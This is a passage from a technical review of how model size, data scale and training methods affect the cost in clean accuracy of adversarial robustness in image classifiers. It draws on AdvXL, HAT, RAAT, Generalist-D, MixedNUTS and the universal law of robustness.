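3. Fine-tune on full-size images of 224×224 pixels with a three-step attack, for about 38 million samples.

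The networks trained on web images are thus adversarially pretrained CLIP image encoders that then learned the ImageNet classes.

They trained three sizes of the plain vision transformer, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, but reported their parameter counts inconsistently. In the text they describe ViT-L and ViT-H as about 2 and 4 times the size of ViT-B, and in one table they list ViT-H at 304 million parameters. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists 86 million for ViT-B, 304 million for ViT-L and 632 million for ViT-H. The 304 million figure therefore belongs to ViT-L, and ViT-L and ViT-H are about 3.5 and 7.3 times the size of ViT-B.

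The results below are for a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and a sample means one image shown once:

| Network | Extra training images, besides ImageNet-1K | Training samples | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 0.29 billion | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 0.29 billion | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 0.29 billion | 76.5 | 54.9 |
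| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 0.29 billion | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.6 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.2 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

### Does the cost fall from ViT-B to ViT-H?

The networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone isolate the effect of size fairly well. Their clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points from ViT-B to ViT-H. AdvXL includes no standard counterparts, so calculating the cost requires a comparison with another team's networks. Wang, Li and colleagues say their ImageNet recipe closely follows that of He and colleagues, who trained the same three sizes on the same images in two ways.

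One way was ordinary training from scratch. The other began with masked pretraining, in which the network sees a quarter of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the rest, before it learns the class labels. Both used only ImageNet-1K. He and colleagues also give the from-scratch results without averaging the weights over training. The costs below are the gaps between their accuracies and AdvXL's:

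| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, AdvXL (%) | 73.0 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| Standard, from scratch (%) | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Standard, from scratch, no weight averaging (%) | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| Standard, masked pretraining (%) | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Cost against from-scratch (points) | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Cost against from-scratch, no averaging (points) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
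| Cost against masked pretraining (points) | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

Whether the cost shrinks as models grow depends almost entirely on the baseline. Measured against from-scratch training, the cost falls by 2.7 points with weight averaging and by 4.7 points without it, but measured against masked pretraining it stays flat. The other measures also depend on the baseline. Adversarially trained networks make 1.53 times as many errors as the from-scratch baseline for ViT-B and 1.39 times as many for ViT-H, but relative to the pretrained networks the ratio rises from 1.65 to 1.79.

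The closest standard counterpart to AdvXL is the network trained from scratch with weight averaging, because AdvXL also trains from scratch. By that comparison the accuracy cost shrinks with size, but partly because ordinary training from scratch makes poor use of a big transformer on 1.28 million images. He and colleagues found that training the larger networks from scratch was unstable and needed strong regularization, and that the networks overfitted without weight averaging. Masked pretraining reached much higher accuracy with the same networks and images. A robust ViT-H might also gain from masked pretraining, so a fair comparison would use it for both.

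AdvXL's pretraining on smaller images also affects these figures. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained ViT-B at full image size throughout, it reached 75.5% clean accuracy, so about 2.5 points of its 9.3-point cost come from the smaller images. It is unclear whether this shortcut lowers clean accuracy equally in larger networks, and a difference of a couple of points would be enough to create or erase the trend. ViT-H was also at a disadvantage because its pretraining used two attack steps, while the smaller networks' pretraining used one. In a test on ViT-B, adding the second step (with a slightly smaller step size) lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

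### What the billion images add

Clean accuracy rose by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7 between ViT-B on ImageNet-1K and ViT-H with DataComp-1B. The larger model accounts for 3.5 points of the clean gain and 2.4 of the robust gain. Adding the web images, with about 17 times as many training samples, accounts for the other 6.8 and 13.3. Size explains about a third of the gain in clean accuracy, compared with about a tenth on CIFAR-10. The range of sizes may account for part of this difference, since the smallest network here is larger than the WRN-28-10 but also learns a much harder task.

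More varied images help even with the same amount of training. When Wang, Li and colleagues added ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet-1K, without increasing the number of training samples, ViT-L gained 1.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.4 of robust accuracy. Training on 2.8 times as many samples added another 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 of robust accuracy. In their early tests on ImageNet-1K alone, longer training had brought diminishing gains.

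Increasing model size also improved robustness more when there was more training data. On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same step raised it by 2.2 points. The gain in clean accuracy was nearly the same in both cases (1.7 and 1.8 points). The architecture with higher clean accuracy changed with scale too. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 0.9 points on ImageNet-1K, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 2.6 points with LAION-400M.

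The robust ViT-H trained with DataComp-1B has 83.3% clean accuracy, 0.2 points more than the standard ViT-H that He and colleagues trained from scratch. The robust network had a thousand times as many distinct images to learn from, so this comparison doesn't show that the accuracy cost has vanished. The robust network is also 3.6 points below the ViT-H with masked pretraining, which used no extra images. A ViT-H trained normally on DataComp-1B would probably be more accurate still, so the true cost is probably above 3.6 points.

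If that standard network reached 89%, the accuracy cost with a billion extra images would be 5.7 points, down from 6.6 points for ViT-H on ImageNet-1K alone. But adversarial training would multiply the errors by 1.52, up from 1.39, and the fall in log-odds would also be larger. Measuring the actual change would require repeating the DataComp-1B training without the attacks, which would take less compute than the adversarial run.

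Wang, Li and colleagues increased model size once more with the data held fixed. They fine-tuned the ViT-H further on 336×336 images and trained ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters, in the same way. With 60% more parameters and 60% more compute, ViT-g reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% for ViT-H, and the two had the same clean accuracy, 83.9%. ViT-g's robust accuracy was the highest in their comparison, 11.4 points above the best earlier network, Swin-L. If ordinary training gains any clean accuracy from the same increase in size, the accuracy cost rose between ViT-H and ViT-g.

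## Can a model of the same size lose less accuracy with a better training method?

Yes, a better training method can reduce the accuracy loss at the same model size, but usually only by a few points. Two recent methods, Generalist++ and Robust Alignment, mostly gain 0 to 5 points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training (the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues) with the same architecture. Because the network was already large enough to reach the higher accuracy, that part of the loss comes from the training method and not from limited capacity.

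A training method shifts the trade-off curve if it gives a network more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy, or more of both. Higher clean accuracy alone doesn't show this, because lowering the TRADES weight β also raises clean accuracy but only moves the network along the same curve.

### Margins wider than the budget

A network's margin at an image is the distance to the nearest point where its answer changes. Resisting attacks with a budget of 8/255 requires a margin only slightly larger than 8/255. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, examined how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training and found that the margin grows more than necessary along some of the directions an attack would take. The extra margin lowers accuracy when it includes images of another class. Liang, Qian and colleagues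 (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds a term to the TRADES loss for extra, deliberately mislabeled images. Each of these helper examples is a training image moved further in the direction of the attack than the budget allows. The network then learns that it doesn't need to keep its original answer that far out. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness.

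### Weaker attacks on images near the boundary

Researchers disagree about how to train on images that lie close to the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight, while HAT and others train on them more gently. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Alignment*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They called a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255) could change the network's prediction. Weakening the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, hardly affected robustness, and a suitably weak attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on boundary samples therefore seem to lower accuracy without adding much robustness.

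Their method, RAAT, uses the weak attack on boundary samples and the full attack on the rest. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results into one picture. It then penalizes the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies.

The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, and the WRN-28-10 has about three times as many parameters as the ResNet-18.

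| Dataset | Network | Plain adversarial training (%) | RAAT (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 | +0.77 / +1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 | +0.05 / +0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.65 | +1.97 / +0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.89 / 27.81 | −0.06 / +0.54 |
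| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.77 / 17.88 | +0.45 / +0.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 49.32 / 21.30 | +1.53 / +1.30 |

RAAT slightly improves the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, since robust accuracy rose in every row and clean accuracy rose or stayed the same. Clean accuracy rose less for the larger network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but more on Tiny-ImageNet, so these results don't show a trend with size.

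The size of the improvement also depends on which method RAAT is compared with. On CIFAR-10, TRADES at β = 6 was about as robust as RAAT, but RAAT had 4.0 points more clean accuracy with the ResNet-18 and 2.2 more with the WRN-28-10. Cons-AT, an earlier method with a similar consistency penalty, came within 0.3 points of RAAT on both clean and robust accuracy with the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 with the WRN-28-10, Cons-AT had about 1 point more clean accuracy than RAAT and almost the same robust accuracy.

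### Many methods on nearly the same curve

Wang, Ye and colleagues also collected published CIFAR-100 results for the ResNet-18, including one for HAT. TE and ADR in the table below train on softened labels, and MAIL gives more weight to images near the boundary. The right-hand column adds the two accuracies:

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | 56.45 | 26.30 | 82.75 |
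| ADR | 56.54 | 26.42 | 82.96 |
| Plain adversarial training | 56.56 | 25.02 | 81.58 |
| RAAT | 58.53 | 25.65 | 84.18 |
| HAT | 59.19 | 23.75 | 82.94 |
| MAIL | 60.74 | 22.44 | 83.18 |

TE, ADR, HAT and MAIL have nearly the same sum of clean and robust accuracy, although their clean accuracies differ by more than 4 points. HAT has 2.7 points more clean accuracy than ADR and 2.7 points less robust accuracy. The two methods work in different ways, but they seem to sit at different points on the same trade-off curve. HAT was also 1.3 points less robust than plain adversarial training here, which doesn't support the claim that it loses no robustness. However, the results come from different teams with different settings, and they cover only one network, so they can't show whether HAT helps large networks more than small ones.

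### A loss that a perfect model would not minimize

Another explanation is that the usual training objective has the wrong target. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, wrote the robust error as

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where B(x) is the set of altered images within the budget, p_d(y|x) is the true probability of each label given the image, and p_θ is the network's estimate. The formula compares the network's answer for the altered image x′ with the truth for the original image x. Suppose an ambiguous picture is a cat with probability 90%, and one allowed alteration makes that 60%. A perfect model would answer 90% and then 60%, but this error would penalize the 60%. Minimizing it therefore favors a network whose answers change too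 little from one image to the next.

Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), changes one symbol, so that the formula compares the network with the truth at the altered image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

A perfect model has zero error by this measure. Pang, Lin and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial problem with a single number as input and two classes, where they knew the true probabilities. The network learned the wrong probabilities when trained with the usual robust error. With SCORE it came close to the true ones, and they attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity.

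Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so nobody can compute SCORE directly. Pang, Lin and colleagues got around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance D, which allows them to prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget. The right-hand inequality means that lowering the usual error helps at first, but the left-hand one means that lowering it far below C makes SCORE worse. In the artificial problem, C was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, and then SCORE rose while the usual error kept falling. This resembles the late drop in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues found, although Pang, Lin and colleagues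 don't claim to have a conclusive explanation.

If this diagnosis is right, a larger network would only fit the wrong target more closely. How much this problem matters on real photographs depends on C, which should be small if few images change meaning within the budget.

The method replaces the KL divergence in an existing training loss with the squared error, because plain distances worked poorly. Pang, Lin and colleagues report that this improved the best existing methods under AutoAttack, with top-ranking results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they added 1 million generated images. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used the method as a baseline and got much worse results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 84.32% to 87.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 44.37% to 32.70%. TRADES at β = 1 reached almost the same clean accuracy with 40.32% robust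 accuracy. The squared-error method also raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy on the larger WRN-32-10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points for the ResNet-18 and 18 for the WRN-32-10.

Accuracy losses that large suggest badly chosen settings, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. The conflicting results leave it unclear whether training with squared error improves the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, and the retest found no such improvement at either model size.

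### Training two copies and averaging their weights

The main proposal of Wang, Mo and colleagues is to stop training one network on two conflicting tasks. Their method, Generalist-D, works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Make two copies of the same network. Train one on ordinary images and the other on attacked images, each with its own training settings.
2. Keep a third copy whose weights are a running average of the other two. Late in training, shift the average away from the adversarially trained copy.
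3. After the first 75 of 120 epochs, load the averaged weights back into both training copies every five epochs, so that they don't drift too far apart.
4. Discard the two training copies and keep the averaged network, which is the same size as an ordinary one.

Loading the averaged weights back too often keeps the copies from specializing. In a test of a related version with three copies, doing it every epoch lowered clean accuracy.

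Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | Plain adversarial training (%) | Generalist-D (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 89.09 / 46.07 | +4.77 / +1.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 91.03 / 52.91 | +3.71 / +6.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 62.97 / 23.96 | +2.87 / +0.09 |
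| CIFAR-100 | WRN-32-10 | 57.74 / 25.64 | 66.66 / 26.86 | +8.92 / +1.22 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 64.02 / 34.96 | 65.48 / 35.88 | +1.46 / +0.92 |
| ImageNet | WRN-50-2 | 68.46 / 38.14 | 68.92 / 39.60 | +0.46 / +1.46 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row, so the method seems to improve the trade-off between them. But some of the baselines are weak. On CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training gave the WRN-32-10 lower clean accuracy than the much smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the slightly smaller WRN-28-10 in the Robust Alignment paper reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy with plain adversarial training. Against that baseline, Generalist-D on the WRN-32-10 would still gain 3.5 points of clean accuracy, but only about 2 points of robust accuracy instead of 6.8.

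The ImageNet gains are small. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, so the WRN-50-2's gain of 0.46 points means 23 more images classified correctly. A version that also trains a third copy against ℓ2 attacks reached 65.38% on the ResNet-50 and 68.70% on the WRN-50-2, a gain of only 0.24 points on the WRN-50-2. They also doubled the number of epochs for ImageNet, which would explain some of the improvement if the baselines trained for the usual time.

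Generalist-D improved clean accuracy less for the larger network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but more on CIFAR-100. With two sizes per dataset and mixed results, we can't tell whether better training helps small or large networks more. In a rough comparison, using a larger network reduced the accuracy loss more than using the better method. Measured against the standard networks that Klabunde and colleagues trained, Generalist-D cuts the ResNet-50's accuracy loss from 11.8 to 10.3 points. The WRN-50-2, which has 2.7 times as many parameters, loses 8.5 points with plain adversarial training and also has higher robust accuracy.

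### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Xie and Yuille's network could switch between a setting for clean images and one for attacked images, but someone had to know which kind was coming. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the robust network's confidence instead. It runs a standard classifier and a robust one on the same image and averages their probabilities, giving the robust one a weight α between 1/2 and 1. Neither network needs further training.

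The calculation is simple because they convert the standard network's output to a probability of 1 for its top class, s, and 0 for all others. If the robust network prefers a different class, r, the mixture gives r a score of αp_r and s a score of (1 − α) + αp_s, where p_r and p_s are the robust network's probabilities. The robust network therefore wins when

$$p_r - p_s > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

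At α = 3/4, the robust network's probability for its predicted class must exceed its probability for any other class by more than 1/3. At α = 1/2, the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the standard network always determines the prediction and the mixture has no useful robustness.

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Even under attack, their correct answers usually have a larger confidence margin than their wrong answers on clean images. The standard network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images, while the robust network usually determines the prediction under attack. MixedNUTS increases the difference in confidence with a nonlinear function. Bai and colleagues choose its three parameters to maximize clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level.

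On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust model and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks designed for the mixture. The stronger attacks matter because converting the standard network's output to 0s and 1s removes the gradients that many attacks need. Changing α moves the mixture along its trade-off curve without retraining. This curve seems better than a single robust network's, since lowering the TRADES weight usually loses far more robust accuracy for the same gain in clean accuracy.

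However, MixedNUTS needs the parameters and compute of both networks, so a fair comparison would be with a single robust network as large as the two together. In matched CIFAR-100 runs by Wang, Pang and colleagues, making a robust WideResNet about seven times as large raised clean accuracy by only 2.2 points, so a second network trained for ordinary accuracy may be a better use of extra parameters. The CIFAR-100 result doesn't show whether the gain from mixing would shrink if the robust network were larger.

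## Why might a small model be forced to give up accuracy?

A small model may be too simple to represent any function that is both accurate and robust, even if a larger one can. Researchers have proved that this happens in some artificial tasks. They have also proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. People often cite the second result as the reason robust models need to be large, but it doesn't show how much clean accuracy a small model loses.

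If a decision boundary stays at least ε away from a correctly classified training image in the ℓ∞ norm, the whole box around the image, with sides of length 2ε, is on the correct side. Suppose that one class has points at (0, 1) and (2, 3) in a plane and the other has a point at (1, 1). A straight line can separate the classes, but no line that does so stays more than 0.25 away from all three points. If ε is 0.4, every such line cuts into at least one box. The boxes of the two classes don't overlap, so a boundary that bends can still separate them.

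This picture explains lost robustness better than lost accuracy. A line can classify all three points correctly and still leave two of the boxes uncut. Showing that a small model must give up clean accuracy requires a task in which the simple ways to be accurate are the ones an attacker can exploit.

### Nakkiran's two tasks

Nakkiran (2019) constructed such tasks in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In one, a coin toss sets the label to +1 or −1. The input is a long list of features, each of which independently equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. The attacker may change every feature by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they output the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

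Each feature is almost useless alone, so an accurate linear classifier has to add up thousands of them. The attacker can then shift all of them slightly in the same direction. The accuracies below follow from the construction, for classifiers that give equal weight to every feature they use:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Sum of 3 features | 51.5 | 13.3 |
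| Sum of 101 features | 58 | About 0 |
| Sum of 10,001 features | 97.7 | About 0 |
| Sum of 10,001 features, each rounded to ±1 first | 97.7 | 97.7 |

The 10,001 features add up to about 200 in the direction of the correct label on average, and the attacker can shift that sum by 5,000. Random noise of the same size does little harm because it averages out. Rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 would undo the attack completely, but a linear classifier can't do this rounding.

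Nakkiran also proved a trade-off for all linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1:

$$\text{adversarial error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

Here γ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. As the standard error approaches 0, the adversarial error has to approach 1.

Rounding makes a classifier only slightly more complicated, but in Nakkiran's other task, an accurate classifier must become much more complicated to be robust. The input is a string of bits z and one extra number, and the label is g(z), where g is a function that is very hard to compute. The extra number is the label multiplied by ε, so a classifier can read the answer from it. An attacker with budget ε can erase or forge that number, and then the only way to find the label is to compute g.

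A model too small to compute g can either read the extra number, which gives 100% clean accuracy and no robustness, or ignore that number and guess, which gives about 50% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Becoming robust therefore lowers its clean accuracy by about 50 points. A model large enough to compute g gets 100% on both. If g is a random function, the size needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. Nakkiran notes that one could instead choose a g that is hard only for networks up to a certain size.

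These theorems prove that limited capacity can cause the accuracy cost, but not that it does so for photographs. Nakkiran contrasts them with the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which classifiers of every size face the trade-off, and rejects that explanation for images because people seem to classify them robustly. Nakkiran also lists two other possible causes. Learning a robust classifier may take more examples, or it may take too much computation even when a suitable classifier exists. A larger model would not necessarily help with either.

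### The universal law of robustness

The tasks above are special cases. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result for nearly any model with adjustable parameters. If a model f fits its training labels better than the noise in them should allow, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \tilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

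The terms are:

- n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input and p is the number of parameters.
- σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. It is above zero if some labels are wrong or ambiguous.
- η is how far the model's average squared error on the training set falls below σ².
- Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the model's output per unit of distance between two inputs. Distance here is the ℓ2 norm.
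- The symbol Ω̃ means "at least of this order" and hides constants and logarithms.

A small Lipschitz constant implies robustness. If a model f outputs +1 at an image and the predicted class changes when the output crosses 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/Lip(f). A model needs about nd parameters to fit the noise while keeping this constant near 1, whereas fitting n labels alone takes about n.

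The theorem depends on three main assumptions. The noise level must be positive, because otherwise a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that fits everything. The parameters must not be enormous, and small changes to them must change the output only slightly. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs:

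$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f and c is a constant. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Nobody has shown that photographs do.

The proof is short in outline:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose that the labels are coin tosses between +1 and −1.
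2. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two shares is at most about exp(−d/L²).
3. About half of the n examples have each label, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. A model with p parameters can represent many functions. Rounding the parameters to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) of them, ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
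5. That chance is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible when the Lipschitz constant is near 1. You can build a smooth function that fits all the training data by storing each image with its label and placing a smooth bump around each image. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

Step 4 needs the limit on parameter size because, without it, a single number with enough digits could encode every function needed. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that huge weights don't let two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation do the same. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for less concentrated inputs and for models with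 several outputs, such as a classifier with ten class scores.

Distillation, which means training a large robust network and compressing it into a small one, doesn't get around the law either. Bubeck and Sellke show that the small network's bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the original. Depth might help a little. One version of their bound for networks with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), which would favor depth over width. Gowal and colleagues found the same preference on CIFAR-10. But the dependence on depth almost disappears if the size of the layers' weights is limited, so the theory gives only weak support for building deeper networks.

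### The law applied to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for three of the WideResNet sizes in the CIFAR-10 experiments, ignoring the constants, the logarithms and the factor η/σ. The other rows change the number of images or the dimension:

| Images | Dimension | 6 million parameters | 36 million | 267 million |
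|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 million | 3,072 | 160 | 65 | 24 |
| 50 million | 40 | 18 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

Since the constants are unknown, only the ratios between the figures mean much. Going from 6 million to 267 million parameters lowers the bound by a factor of 6.7 in every row. Taken at face value, the top row fits the capacity explanation well, because the smallest network would have to be steep somewhere while the largest would have just enough parameters to be smooth.

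The dimension d is also uncertain. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so real images probably occupy a much smaller region than all possible pixel values, and the relevant d may be the dimension of that region. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension were also about 40, even the smallest network would have three times as many parameters as the law requires. But they warn that data confined to a small region can behave as though it had a higher dimension.

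Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results from the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, though they call the comparison highly speculative. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The law roughly matches these results, and fits them better than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

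*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* estimates that robust ImageNet networks need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 100 million to 1 billion in use at the time, and suggests that good robust models might not exist yet because networks are too small. This estimate assumes that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, or in the thousands. With the published estimate of 40 and the same 14 million images, the figure falls to 560 million parameters, and with the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K it falls to about 51 million. Because these estimates differ by a factor of up to about 2,000, they can't settle whether today's networks are too small.

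A thousand times as many images raises the law's bound by a factor of 32, but the bound applies only to models that fit their training labels better than the noise allows. The rows with 50 million images, where adding generated images made robust networks both more accurate and more robust, therefore don't contradict the law. In the experiments of Wang, Pang and colleagues, a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a pool of 50 million generated images drew only about 16 million of them, so it can't have memorized the rest. Bubeck and Sellke likewise point out that stopping training early, before a model starts to fit the noise, could avoid the need for a large model.

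### Why the law does not predict clean accuracy

The law relates a model's size to its training error and smoothness. It doesn't include clean test accuracy, and there is no simple way to add it.

The law of robustness implies that if adversarial training forces a small model to be smooth, the model can't fit its training labels better than the noise level. But a perfect classifier's training error would also be about equal to the noise level, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in widely used datasets are inaccurate or mislabeled. A small, smooth model that can't memorize wrong labels may therefore lose no accuracy on new images.

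The law can explain lost accuracy only if "noise" includes images that are hard but learnable. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret noise this way and think of σ² as the error rate of reasonably good ordinary models. A small smooth model would then miss hard images that a larger one could learn. This interpretation is plausible for networks, which may treat a rare but correct example much like a wrong label, but it is not part of the proof.

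The law also makes size a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one. A network with 267 million parameters is large enough to be smooth, but after ordinary training, attacks still fool it almost every time. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work proved extra parameters sufficient for smoothness in one simplified model of network training but found that they did not help in another.

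The law differs from the experiments in other ways too. It concerns squared error and ℓ2 distances, while the usual image attacks limit the change to each pixel. The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all inputs, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. Bubeck and Sellke mention that a function can fit the labels with an extremely small average slope, so a steep slope at some inputs need not matter for typical images.

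### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant has another drawback for classifiers. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 10 makes its Lipschitz constant 10 times larger without changing a single prediction. von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They prove that if a classifier fits noisy labels better than the noise allows, then its class stability is at most of order

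$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when there are at least as many parameters as examples and the dimension is high. A classifier with about one parameter per example must therefore lie close to a boundary on average, and a stable one again needs about nd parameters. The proof still assumes isoperimetry. It covers a finite set of classifiers, and the version for continuously adjustable parameters needs a stricter measure of stability.

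von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional ones on CIFAR-10, until they fit at least 99% of the training images. Class stability increased with width and then leveled off. They suggest that it stops rising because even the best classifier has only a limited distance to its boundary, and pushing the boundary further away would lower accuracy.

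This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues, in which wider networks had lower perturbation stability. But they trained their networks with TRADES, and perturbation stability is a share of images, not a distance. The networks in *The Price of Robustness* only had to fit their training images, and the fully connected ones reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. These networks test the theory, but they are not good evidence about the accuracy cost in modern image classifiers.

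### Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\eta\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}\right)$$

The dimension d enters the bound through isoperimetry. For a general distribution without this property, the chance that a smooth function's output strays far from its average no longer shrinks as d grows, so step 2 of the proof loses its factor of d. A smooth fit would then need only about as many parameters as examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so √(n/p) is already 0.09 for the 6-million-parameter network, and this bound places no real restriction on any network tested.

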